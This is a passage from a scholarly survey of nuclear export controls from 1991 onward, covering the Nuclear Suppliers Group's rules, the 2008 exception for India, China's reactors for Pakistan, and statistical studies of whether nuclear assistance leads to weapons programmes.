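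Pakistan's programme exposed another weakness in the export limits. Pressure on open sales led France to abandon its plan to supply a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan built a bomb with enriched uranium instead. A. Q. Khan's network bought parts from ordinary Western companies, and the trigger list did not cover goods with both nuclear and other uses. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered the network trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that centrifuges need. Washington then quietly asked other members to stop such sales to Pakistan. North Korea and Iran later obtained Pakistani enrichment technology. Gheorghe regards these two cases as exceptions that show how few buyers dared to deal with outside suppliers, but North Korea is also the only state to have become nuclear-armed after 1991.

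R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) raises a more basic objection, arguing that states can build centrifuges without importing them. If so, export limits can delay a determined state but not stop it, and the small number of nuclear-armed states must be due more to states' own choices than to these limits. George Vest, the American official who helped to found the suppliers' group, had conceded part of this point by early 1976, when he wrote that the guidelines could not prevent "indigenous" weapons programmes. Gheorghe replies only in general terms that working alone is costly and may be inefficient. The sales data cannot show whether states need imports, because they count whole plants and leave out components. Pakistan's case cannot show this either, because Khan had both stolen designs and imported parts.

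Iraq used both routes. *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe's later book extending the theory, lists Iraq and Brazil as latecomers that faced disciplined suppliers. Yet after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a secret Iraqi weapons programme that had relied on foreign help. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to make equipment that was on the suppliers' list. The discovery helped prompt the suppliers to meet again after more than thirteen years.

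## 1991 to 2010: overlapping export rules and the exception for India

The suppliers met again in March 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up that December, the United States did not have to negotiate nuclear export policy with an equal for most of the next two decades. In 1992 the suppliers adopted the strict safeguards rule that France and West Germany had blocked in the 1970s, and in 2008 they exempted India from it at American request.

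### The Warsaw rule of 1992

Twenty-seven supplier states, including France and Germany, met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992. Under the policy in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), a supplier should not send anything on the trigger list to a "non-nuclear-weapon State" unless that state has accepted full-scope safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of that term included India, Pakistan and Israel, regardless of any nuclear weapons they had built.

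The rule changed little for the treaty's members, which already had to accept such inspections. India, however, could have bought a power reactor in 1990 by opening only that plant to inspectors. Under a new contract in 1993, it would have had to open all its nuclear plants, which it could not do without giving up its weapons programme.

The suppliers allowed two exceptions to the rule. They could still send items essential to the safe operation of an existing plant if that plant was under safeguards, and the policy did not apply to "existing agreements and contracts". When the group wrote the rule into its guidelines at Lucerne in 1993, Russia and Germany disagreed about setting an end date for these older agreements. They settled on a promise of "best endeavours", according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 198-201 from FCO 177-1349* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file.

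The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) records that the Warsaw meeting also adopted controls on about 65 kinds of industrial goods with nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Pakistan and Iraq had exploited the lack of such controls. By then, France's old objection to full-scope safeguards had lost its force because France was about to join the treaty itself.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew from 15 members in 1977 to 45 in 2008. China, which had long called the group discriminatory, joined in 2004. The older Zangger Committee kept its weaker rule, which requires safeguards only on what a member supplies to a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supplying a new reactor to Pakistan could therefore comply with the committee's rule but break those of the Suppliers Group. The committee had 39 members in 2026, according to a paper reprinted in the James Martin Center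 for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), and most of them also belonged to the Suppliers Group.

The two bodies borrowed from each other. The committee kept revising its trigger list while the Suppliers Group was not meeting, and by 1990 its list was much more detailed than the group's. In 2007 the committee adopted procedures to make it easier to keep its list in line with the group's.

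### American pressure and reward

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons examines why and when states accept the treaty, and attributes the spread of nuclear rules mainly to American leadership. Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) set out her argument and several objections to it in *Roundtable Review 15-35*. Gibbons sorts states by how embedded they are in the American-led order, from highly embedded to antagonistic. To get them to accept the treaty, the United States can use low-cost diplomacy, high-cost diplomacy, rewards or coercion. Highly embedded states should need less persuading than antagonistic ones.

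Indonesia took little interest in the treaty for most of the 1970s, until it wanted power reactors that suppliers were reluctant to sell to non-members. In August 1978 its research minister, B. J. Habibie, told parliament that the time had come to ratify because ratifying would lead to talks on aid, especially nuclear cooperation. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, joined in 1988 under American pressure, after buying Chinese missiles of a type designed to carry nuclear warheads.

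The largest test came in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended and its members had to decide how long to extend it. Indonesia wanted the United States to agree to a nuclear test ban in return for a permanent extension. Gibbons argues that the United States divided the non-aligned states by persuading South Africa not to support this demand, and that countries without nuclear weapons received no legally binding commitments in exchange for making the treaty permanent. They did receive political promises, including one to complete a test-ban treaty by 1996. The UN General Assembly adopted that treaty on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

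Miller thinks Gibbons understates the role of coercion, especially in 1995. Another reviewer, Michal Onderco, gives other governments more of the credit for sustaining the treaty. Tom Sauer doubts that the treaty has succeeded, because the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since it was signed. Gibbons replies that people in the 1960s expected far more nuclear-armed states. Campbell Craig, who introduces the debate, points out that a failed prediction does not prove the treaty made the difference, though he guesses that there would be more nuclear-armed states today without it.

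Gibbons's cases mostly concern American efforts to bring states under the rules, but the United States used its influence to let India conduct nuclear trade while it remained outside the treaty.

### How international bodies rank themselves and divide their work

Gibbons treats international bodies mainly as tools that the United States builds and uses. C. Randall Henning and Tyler Pratt start from the relations between the bodies, and describe any regime complex by two features.

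One feature of a complex of institutions is its authority relations, meaning how far its member bodies form a hierarchy. This is measured by whether one body can direct the others and whether governments that belong to several bodies favour one of them. The second feature is how the bodies divide tasks, by function or by region. A complex can have either feature without the other.

Clear authority and a division of labour among institutions both affect how much states change their behaviour to comply. If one body has clear authority, the others are less likely to adopt conflicting rules, and a state has less chance to pick whichever rule suits it. If each body does a different job, a dissatisfied state has no ready substitute for the one it dislikes and may try to found a new one.

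| Authority | Tasks | Expected result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ranking | Separate | High compliance, little institutional change | Financial regulation |
| Clear ranking | Overlapping | Moderate compliance; states move issues between existing bodies | Peacekeeping |
| No clear ranking | Separate | Moderate compliance; states found new bodies | Climate change |
| No clear ranking | Overlapping | Low compliance; states do both | Biodiversity |

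International organisations can establish a ranking among themselves without a treaty that sets one out. In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018), Pratt says an organisation defers to another when it accepts the other's exercise of authority, for example by adopting its rules. Pratt looked for deference in more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. It was fairly rare, with an organisation deferring to any given other organisation in about 6 percent of its documents in a given year, on average.

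Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to work on separate parts of a problem, which suggests that deference saves effort. Organisations with weaker members tended to defer to those with more powerful members, and in Pratt's corrected results the difference in the number of major powers between organisations was statistically significant in all three versions of the model. Pratt's earlier paper, *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes* (2015), found that organisations coordinate their rules more when they share members and when a large central organisation gives them a common point of reference.

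None of these data concern nuclear trade, but the suppliers' bodies fit parts of the pattern. They share most of their members, have brought their lists closer together, and leave inspection to the IAEA. However, they don't defer to the IAEA on which states may buy, which was the question India raised.

### From an ordered system to a fragmented one

A 2023 article in the *Review of International Political Economy* argues that authority over nuclear arms control has become more contested over time. Around 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA were the central institutions, and other agreements supported them or covered separate matters such as weapons in space. The number of institutions has since grown from a handful to more than 50, and several now claim an equal right to regulate nuclear transfers. Henning and Pratt expect the opposite pattern, in which competing institutions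 settle their roles over time because one prevails or each specialises.

In this account, a shock exposes a gap in the rules. Governments find the central institution hard to reform, so some of them act through another body or create one. This weakens the central institution and gives governments an alternative after the next shock, so they have less reason to compromise. Each round makes the original order harder to restore.

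This is more likely when the central institution is weak because it leaves out important states or cannot easily change its rules, when international officials have little freedom to settle conflicts themselves, and when the leading states want different things.

| Turning point | What governments did |
|---|---|
| India's test, 1974 | Formed the Suppliers Group outside the IAEA |
| End of the Cold War and discovery of Iraq's programme | Strengthened IAEA inspections, but controlled goods with both nuclear and other uses through the Suppliers Group |
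| North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, the Khan network and fear of nuclear terrorism | Set up an informal scheme to intercept shipments, passed binding rules through the UN Security Council, limited enrichment and reprocessing sales through the G8, and made the exception for India |

The article traces the history of each decision to see whether earlier institutions steered governments towards it. After Iraq, for example, many countries without nuclear weapons regarded refusals to sell dual-use goods as a breach of their right to peaceful technology. The suppliers acted through their own group, so they did not have to persuade these countries. From 1995, countries that belonged to no exclusive group held up reforms within the treaty, which was their only means of influence. This gave the suppliers another reason to act elsewhere.

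This is plausible for the controls on dual-use goods but less convincing for the safeguards rule that the same suppliers adopted in Warsaw. They bypassed the IAEA in making the rule, but it required buyers to accept the agency's fullest inspections and so extended the agency's reach. Counting institutions does not distinguish a new body that competes with the IAEA from one that gives it more work. The article also acknowledges that it cannot test its condition about officials' freedom to act, because that freedom hardly varied over the period.

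### How India got its exception

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and had no intention of giving them up, but it wanted foreign reactors and fuel. In 2005 George W. Bush's administration agreed to open civil nuclear trade with it. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes a three-year American campaign to change the suppliers' rules. *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* (Sengupta and Mazzetti 2008) calls the deal a symbol of deepening strategic ties between the two countries. Russia and France had commercial reasons to agree to the change. They had already expressed interest in selling to India and, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NSG approves nuclear trade with India* (2008) pointed out, would not need the approval of the US Congress.

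India first negotiated a safeguards agreement for its civil plants, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008. The Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the exception. More than a dozen initially tried to, including China and Japan, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US-India nuclear agreement approved by 45-nation group*. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, wanted conditions that would end trade if India tested again. The Arms Control Association reported that Howard Berman, a US congressman, asked the US government for the same thing. A first meeting in August ended without agreement.

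The group met again in Vienna on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated the country's commitments, including its moratorium on tests. John Rood, the chief American negotiator, said this gave the talks the "necessary reassurance and momentum". That night's session ended at 2.30 in the morning. The main remaining dispute was whether the text should say that all cooperation would stop automatically after an Indian test.

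Accounts differ on which states were still holding out. Pacific Forum (2019), a research institute in Hawaii, names Austria and Ireland, reportedly encouraged by China, and says New Zealand had already accepted the revised text. News reports at the time counted New Zealand among the last three. China was asking for another round of talks. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, wrote that Bush apparently had to intervene directly with the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, to overcome Beijing's opposition. Austria said it agreed because India had pledged not to start a new arms race or share nuclear technology, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. The group adopted the exception on 6 September.

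*INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, published by the IAEA in 2008, lets suppliers sell India trigger-list items and dual-use goods for safeguarded civil plants.

| | Treaty member without nuclear weapons | India from September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Renounces them | Keeps them |
| Safeguards | On all nuclear material in peaceful use | On the plants India declares civil |
| Nuclear tests | Forbidden by the treaty | Voluntary moratorium |
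| Reactors and fuel | May import them | May import them for safeguarded civil plants |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Suppliers show restraint | Suppliers show the same restraint |

India also promised to accept wider IAEA inspection powers at its civil plants, to follow the group's export guidelines and to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it. Several of these promises continued existing policy, so they required little change from India. In return, the group's chair would consult India about changes to the guidelines, but India did not yet gain the membership it later sought.

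The states that wanted an automatic penalty for testing did not get one. Instead, member governments will meet and consult under the group's ordinary procedure if any member thinks circumstances require it. Arms Control Wonk noted that suppliers believed they had a political commitment from India not to test and could isolate it again if it did, while India understood the deal differently.

Congress approved the American agreement with India within weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, welcomed the end of the country's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" (Singh 2008, *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

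Many critics said the exception undermined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because India received the treaty's main civil benefit without giving up the bomb. Their legal argument was weaker than it sounds. For exports to non-members, Article III requires safeguards only on the exported goods, and the exception met that standard. The group had added the requirement for full-scope safeguards itself, and this was the rule it relaxed. The critics had a stronger political case, since the treaty's members had endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply in 1995, in the same package of decisions that made the treaty permanent. They had accepted those safeguards themselves, and India now had the same access to reactors without them.

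### China's reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not receive it. Soon after the Vienna decision, it announced that China would help it build two more power reactors, according to *Getting to Zero Update*, the newsletter of the disarmament institute BASIC.

China had agreed to build its first power reactor in Pakistan, at Chashma in Punjab, before the Warsaw rule existed. It signed the contract for a second in May 2004, the month it joined the Suppliers Group. For states that joined after 1992, the guidelines apply the rule only to agreements made after they joined, so both reactors were exempt. Diplomats call this "grandfathering". Russia used the same exemption to build reactors in India under a 1988 agreement.

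The sale of the third and fourth reactors was harder to defend. By 2010 China maintained that they too fell under an earlier agreement with Pakistan, while American officials said the sale would need an exception like India's. The dispute was about what counts as an existing agreement. If only a contract for a particular reactor counts, the new units were not covered, but if a general promise of cooperation is enough, a supplier could keep adding reactors for decades. The 1992 statement mentions "agreements" as well as "contracts", which supports China's reading, but it also stresses the importance of bringing all supplies into line with the new policy.

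China had been building reactors in Pakistan since the 1990s and might have sold more even without the Indian deal, though the timing makes the sale look like a response and Pakistan presented it as one. The Indian exception probably mattered more by making the sale awkward to oppose, since the United States had just arranged nuclear trade for a country with the same legal status as Pakistan.

### American strategy or the suppliers' own rules

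The simplest explanation is that the rules followed American strategy. The United States favoured strict conditions in 1992, when it feared that other states would secretly pursue nuclear weapons as Iraq had, and later sought an exception for India when it wanted the country as a partner. It drafted the proposal, and the president intervened personally with the leader of the most powerful opponent. No institution changed India's nuclear status against American wishes, and Pakistan, whose sponsor was China, got no exception.

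The group's rules still affected the outcome. The campaign for the exception took three years, and the suppliers based their decision on commitments from India. By then India had a plan to separate its civil plants from its military ones in stages, and had negotiated a safeguards agreement for the civil ones. France and Russia both wanted the business, but neither signed contracts for additional reactors until the exception was in place. They may have been respecting the rule, or they may have seen no point in angering the United States when it was about to remove the obstacle.

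The choice of body also mattered. Giving India the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state would have required amending the treaty, which involved far more governments, many of them hostile. The Suppliers Group was smaller, and its members stood to profit from the trade. This supports the 2023 article's claim that a second body gives powerful states another route. But the group had also created the obstacle, since without its Warsaw rule suppliers could have sold India safeguarded reactors throughout the 1990s and no exception would have been necessary.

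American power therefore explains why India got an exception, and the suppliers' rules explain much of its timing and terms. Both explain the Chinese sales less well. The United States was still the world's strongest state, and the Suppliers Group had a rule against new sales of this kind, but China went ahead after finding a reading of the rule that allowed them.

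## Since 2008: what counts of nuclear transfers show

The history of a single decision, such as India's exception, can show why suppliers acted as they did in that case, but not how often the same causes matter elsewhere. Since 2008, political scientists have tried to find out using long lists of nuclear transfers. They record who helped whom, add the states that could have received help but did not, and test which characteristics distinguish the two groups. These studies cover about 150 countries over half a century but, unlike Colgan and Miller's study of a single episode, contain almost nothing about officials' reasoning.

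Studies of recipients usually treat each country in each year as one observation, so Egypt in 1960 and Egypt in 1961 count separately. Studies of suppliers use pairs of states, such as France and Israel.

### Who supplies sensitive technology

Matthew Kroenig compiled a list of sensitive nuclear transfers up to 2000. A transfer counts if a state without nuclear weapons receives a bomb design, a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or assistance with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Reactors, reactor fuel, bombers and missiles do not count. Two sources had to confirm each case. His *Importing the Bomb* (2009) lists 12 recipients and 14 supplier-recipient pairs.

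| Supplier | Recipients of sensitive help |
|---|---|
| France | Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Egypt |
| China | Pakistan, Iran, Algeria |
| Pakistan | Iran, Libya, North Korea |
| Soviet Union | China |
| Italy | Iraq |
| West Germany | Brazil |

The United States does not appear. Its weapons help to Britain from 1958 falls outside the definition because Britain already had the bomb.

Kroenig's explanation starts from the supplier's military power, meaning its ability to invade the recipient. A state that could invade loses a great deal when the recipient gets a bomb. It can no longer attack safely, its threats become less believable, and a crisis in the region may draw it in. It also loses influence over allies that no longer need its protection, which is the danger Colgan and Miller see for the leader of a hierarchy. A state too weak to invade has none of these advantages to lose, and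 it may gain if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

*Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), a summary on the political science blog Good Authority, reports that in Kroenig's data for 1951 to 2000, suppliers were more likely to help states that they could not easily overpower and states that shared an enemy with them. Suppliers were less likely to help anyone if they depended on a superpower for security or had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Economic motives made little difference. Gheorghe, by contrast, thinks suppliers mainly want market share, but most of the transfers Gheorghe counts are reactors, which Kroenig leaves out.

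Fourteen pairs are a weak basis for conclusions about suppliers. France, China and Pakistan account for 11 of them, so any trait these three share will look like a cause of nuclear sharing. Italy and West Germany both relied on American protection when they made their sales, contrary to Kroenig's finding about superpower pressure.

Soviet help to China also fits Kroenig's theory badly. The Soviet Union was much stronger than China and shared a long border with it, so the theory implies that it should have refused. Kroenig attributes the help partly to Soviet fear of an American attack on China after the Taiwan crisis of August 1958. But the Soviets had promised the sample bomb in October 1957, when Khrushchev wanted Mao's political support. That motive fits the date better, and a theory of hierarchy would predict this kind of reward for loyalty.

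### Who gets civil help

Civil agreements are far more common, which makes them easier to study statistically. Fuhrmann asked why suppliers sign them in a 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. A 2009 article by Fuhrmann used data on more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of governments from 1950 to 2000.

Two states were more likely to sign an agreement if they were military allies or shared an enemy, and less likely if they had been in armed conflict with each other. Democracies also tended to help other democracies. Fuhrmann concludes that suppliers use civil nuclear help as a tool of grand strategy, to keep alliances strong and to build ties with states that can help contain a shared adversary.

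Concern about the spread of weapons had little visible effect on nuclear transfers. States that were pursuing a bomb were more likely than others to receive civil help, and states that had legally renounced one were less likely, although Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with civil nuclear technology. States pursuing a bomb had more reason to ask for technology, so the result does not prove that suppliers favoured them.

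Fuhrmann also examined ten cases that the statistical model failed to predict. They include American help to Indonesia in the early 1960s, Soviet help to Yugoslavia from 1956 and Canada's deal with Romania. All three recipients were uncommitted or had loosened their ties to their own bloc. A theory of rival hierarchies should be most useful in such cases, because a variable for existing alliances cannot capture a leader's attempt to win over a state that isn't yet its ally. However, Canada's motive in Romania seems to have been mainly commercial, so not every unexpected deal was a bid for influence.

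The dissertation also tested whether the misses arose because new suppliers behave differently from established ones or because suppliers favour countries with oil. Neither explanation received significant support. Three of the ten cases (West Germany with Brazil, Italy with Iraq, and China with Algeria) also appear among Kroenig's sensitive pairs, so the model missed some of the deals that mattered most for proliferation.

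Counting agreements is also a crude measure, because an agreement may lead to a power station, a few training visits or nothing at all. Among agreements signed or announced between 2000 and 2015, the United States was especially prominent in safety and security, while Russia led in building reactors and supplying fuel. Counting all agreements equally would make the two suppliers look more alike than they were.

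### Whether sensitive help leads to a bomb

Kroenig then tested whether sensitive help makes recipients more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The test covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, or 5,901 country-years. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, Kroenig found that states with such help were at 8.1 times the risk of acquiring a bomb in a given year as states without it. Among the 18 countries with a weapons programme, the risk was 4.4 times as high.

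Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 2.3 to 28 for the first ratio and 1.1 to 17 for the second. Sensitive help probably raises the risk, but the increase could be small or very large.

The lower ratio among states with weapons programmes suggests that some of the larger effect arose because recipients already wanted weapons. Miller dates the start of Pakistan's weapons programme to January 1972, two years before the first French help on Kroenig's list. French help could not have caused Pakistan's decision to start the programme, though French and later Chinese help could have made that decision easier to carry out. China's help in the 1980s included highly enriched uranium and a bomb design.

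The recipients were unusual in other ways. In 75 percent of the country-years that followed sensitive help, the country had passed Kroenig's threshold for industrial capacity, compared with 23 percent of the others. In 76 percent, it was in a long-running rivalry, compared with 27 percent of the others. To account for such differences, Kroenig matched each country-year that followed help with a similar one from a country that had received none. In the matched sample of 280 country-years, the ratio rose to almost 13. But Kroenig did not match countries on whether they already had a weapons programme, so the higher ratio may still partly reflect existing programmes.

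The result also depends on very few states. It stayed statistically significant when Kroenig removed China, Israel or Pakistan individually from the data, but not when he removed any two of them.

With so few cases, each decision about what belongs on the list can noticeably change the count. The list omits India, although an American company helped design the plant that separated its plutonium. It also omits Romania, which bought French hot cells in 1978, although Kroenig's definition gives hot cells as an example of a key component. Adding India would create a fourth success for sensitive help, and adding Romania would create another failure. The list includes Egypt for French reprocessing help in 1980, yet in the article's case studies Egypt is an example of a state that failed to find a substantial supplier. Kroenig explains selected exclusions in a companion article, but other researchers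 could reasonably decide some of these cases differently.

North Korea is weak evidence that the finding holds after 2000. It received Pakistani enrichment technology from 1997 and tested a bomb in 2006, but Miller notes that by 1992 IAEA analysts thought it had probably made the plutonium for its first bomb or two. Simply counting it as a fourth success would credit Pakistan with something North Korea had largely done before the help arrived.

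### Whether civil help leads to weapons programmes

Kroenig also tested the effect of foreign help with research and power reactors. States that had received it were, if anything, less likely to acquire a bomb. Kroenig suggests that the treaty's bargain, in which countries give up weapons in return for civil technology, may be working.

Fuhrmann concluded the opposite in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. According to Fuhrmann's dissertation, this could happen because civil projects give a country trained people, useful equipment and a nuclear bureaucracy. These make a bomb more feasible to build and the government more willing to try.

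Civil goods are sometimes hard to tell from military ones. Hospitals break up kidney stones with a machine called a lithotripter, which uses a high-precision electronic switch that can also set off a nuclear weapon. A United Nations embargo still allowed Iraq to import medical equipment, and in 1998 Iraq bought several of these machines and asked for 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany approved the machines, but Iraq never received the spare switches.

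Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, expert advice and equipment. According to Miller's summary, it found that states that received technical aid on the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The type of aid matters because about 80 percent of the agency's members receive some technical assistance each year, according to the political scientist Getmansky. Much of it concerns medicine, agriculture or basic science, so simply comparing states with and without IAEA help would reveal little.

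Miller (2017) asked more narrowly whether countries with nuclear energy programmes, defined as having a power reactor in operation or under construction, were more likely to start pursuing a bomb. The main tests cover 1954 to 2000. In any given year, 0.51 percent of countries with an energy programme started to pursue a bomb, compared with 0.20 percent of those without one. When Miller counted only countries with a working reactor as having a programme, their rate was lower than that of other countries, at 0.17 percent compared with 0.25 percent.

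Those percentages imply only 15 weapons programmes. Four began in countries with a reactor operating or under construction, and only one of those, Argentina's, began in a country with a working reactor. One programme in 592 country-years is too few to establish a rate. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9 percent, nearly four times the rate for countries without a working reactor.

Richer and more industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs, so Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for economic or political differences. None showed a statistically significant effect of energy programmes, and in seven the estimate was negative. In one model that adjusted for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the odds of pursuing a bomb by 40 percent, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied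 the odds by more than seven.

Energy programmes also made little difference to whether states that sought a bomb acquired one. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. Counting North Korea, a debatable case, among the countries with an energy programme changes the success rates to 50 percent with one and 29 percent without. Using other researchers' dates for weapons programmes mostly removes or reverses the advantage of having an energy programme.

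Miller's explanation is that a power industry attracts attention and gives a country more to lose. American intelligence agencies underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors in 15 percent of the assessments Miller examined, compared with 52 percent for other countries. But they overestimated the programmes of countries with reactors in 48 percent of assessments, compared with 15 percent for other countries, so they were only slightly more accurate about countries with reactors overall. Power reactors seem to have made American analysts more suspicious, which could discourage a weapons programme even when the analysts were wrong. Among countries that pursued a bomb, those with energy programmes faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for those without.

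| Study | What counts as help | Effect on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Bomb designs, weapon-grade material, enrichment or reprocessing plants | Higher chance of acquiring a bomb |
| Kroenig | Foreign help with a research or power reactor | Lower chance of acquiring one in some models |
| Fuhrmann | Civil cooperation, including training and research reactors | Higher chance of pursuing and acquiring one |
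| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | Higher chance of pursuing or acquiring one |
| Miller | A power reactor operating or under construction, whoever built it | No clear effect |

Much of the disagreement comes from countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller identifies 24 of them in Fuhrmann's data. Five of these (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued nuclear weapons at some point. Fuhrmann counts the five among the states with civil agreements, while Miller lists them, along with China, Israel and North Korea, as the eight countries that pursued a bomb without an energy programme.

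Both findings could be right. Training and a research reactor give a country skills that it could use for weapons, and it would lose little if suppliers withdrew this help. A country with power stations has those skills too, but it also needs foreign fuel, and sanctions could leave it short of electricity. The five countries do not settle whether this is so, because some of their civil agreements may have come after they began to seek a bomb.

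Miller lists 28 countries that had energy programmes but never pursued weapons. The list is weaker evidence of restraint than the total suggests. Seven of the 28 inherited their reactors when they became independent around the end of the Cold War, and Czechoslovakia appears alongside both of its successor states. Four others never completed their reactors. The list still includes Japan, West Germany and Sweden, which had advanced industries and serious security fears.

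### How selection could mislead

Suppliers choose which countries get reactors, so comparing countries with and without them can overstate or understate the effect of reactors on weapons programmes. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 have a strong reason to want a bomb and 80 do not. Without a reactor, 40 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second would start a weapons programme.

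Suppose that a reactor does raise these chances, to 60 and 10 percent. Suppliers are cautious and give reactors to only 5 of the 20 risky countries but to 40 of the 80 others. Among the countries with reactors, 3 risky ones and 4 others start weapons programmes, or about 16 percent of the total. Among those without, 6 risky ones and 2 others do, or about 15 percent. A researcher who could not tell which countries were risky would see almost equal rates and conclude that reactors have no effect on weapons programmes.

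Now suppose that reactors have no effect, but the countries that want a bomb try hardest to get them. If those countries obtain 15 reactors and the other 80 obtain 20, reactors will look dangerous.

| | Cautious suppliers; reactors raise the risk | Eager buyers; reactors have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes among countries with reactors | 7 of 45 (16%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Weapons programmes among countries without reactors | 8 of 55 (15%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

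Both patterns occurred in real nuclear trade. The United States and others tried to stop Libya and Iran, which already had weapons programmes, from building power reactors. Miller notes that this worked only in Libya and thinks such refusals were rare. Fuhrmann found that states pursuing a bomb received more civil help. This resembles the second pattern, which would make agreements look more dangerous than they are.

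Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing countries with similar industries and rivalries, as Kroenig, Fuhrmann and Miller all do. They cannot fully control for a government's wish for a bomb, because governments usually hide it. Adding more controls can also conceal a real effect. Suppose a power programme leads to a bomb by giving a country an excuse to import a reprocessing plant. A model that controls for such imports will then miss the danger from the power programme. Miller leaves sensitive assistance and treaty membership out of the main models for this reason.

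### What the counts can say about hierarchy

Together, the studies of suppliers show a pattern that a theory of hierarchy would predict. Dominant states shared civil technology with their allies but mostly kept sensitive technology to themselves. Suppliers that depended on a superpower were also less likely to share sensitive technology. This pattern would let a dominant state reward its followers without making them independent. But Kroenig and Fuhrmann explain it through military power and shared enemies, without assuming that any state accepts another's authority.

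Alliances are a poor measure of authority. France and West Germany were both American allies in the 1960s, but Washington had much more influence over West Germany. Lake's measures of American authority would distinguish the two better. Kroenig's figures for recipients show little connection between alliances and sensitive nuclear help. Before matching, countries had a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state in 46 percent of the country-years that followed sensitive help and in 47 percent of the others. That variable covers a pact with any nuclear-armed state, so it does not show whether the protector was also the supplier.

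Competition between hierarchies involves at least three states: two leading states and a country they both want to influence. Data on pairs of states record each leading state's relationship with that country separately. To test whether leading states outbid each other, researchers would need to know what one offered and when, and whether the other then improved its terms.

Lists of signed nuclear agreements leave out losing bids. They include Canada's sale to Romania but not the Soviet offer that preceded it. They also omit the reprocessing plant that South Korea nearly bought from France, although American pressure to stop that sale is better evidence of how a dominant state behaves than many completed sales are. Researchers have reconstructed rival bids for only a few buyers, and some of that work suggests that suppliers cared about market share at least as much as strategy.

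IAEA aid might offer another test, since an international body distributes it. Getmansky studied how the agency allocated it from 2000 to 2004 and found that countries whose policy preferences differed from those of the United States could become more likely to receive it. This suggests that US influence over the agency did not simply direct aid to countries friendly to the US, though these data are limited evidence about earlier periods.

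Most of the other tests stop in 2000, so they describe a market that the United States and its allies still largely supplied. *Post-Cold War Civilian Nuclear Cooperation And Implications For Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nguyen and Yim, 2016) also considers China, Russia, new uranium suppliers and multinational companies, and emphasises the importance of bilateral commercial cooperation in preventing proliferation.

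Miller's case studies show in more detail how civil trade can create influence. In the late 1940s Sweden planned a single programme to generate electricity and obtain plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and diverting them to military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then decided that light-water reactors made more financial sense. These needed enriched uranium, which the United States sold cheaply to encourage their adoption. The fuel came with American inspections.

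Taiwan became even more dependent. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands over its nuclear programme. Most argued for accepting them because nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. This shows that Washington had leverage, but the officials did not say that Washington had a right to decide.

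## 2010 to 2026: Russia and China as nuclear suppliers and the American response

The United States had leverage over Sweden and Taiwan because it sold them nuclear fuel and materials. It has since lost most of the reactor export market to Russia, and China has begun to compete.

### How far the United States fell behind

*The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023) cites a count of 33 power reactors that foreign suppliers had started building since 2000. Russia and China supplied 19 of them and the United States four. By another count, Russia began 14 reactors abroad between 1990 and 2019, and American companies, including their joint ventures with Japanese firms, began seven. Westinghouse, the best-known American reactor company, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. A year later Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, had contracts for 22 reactors in nine countries.

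Russia and China also account for most of the reactors now planned internationally, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. Plans are a weaker measure than construction starts, because many planned reactors never get built.

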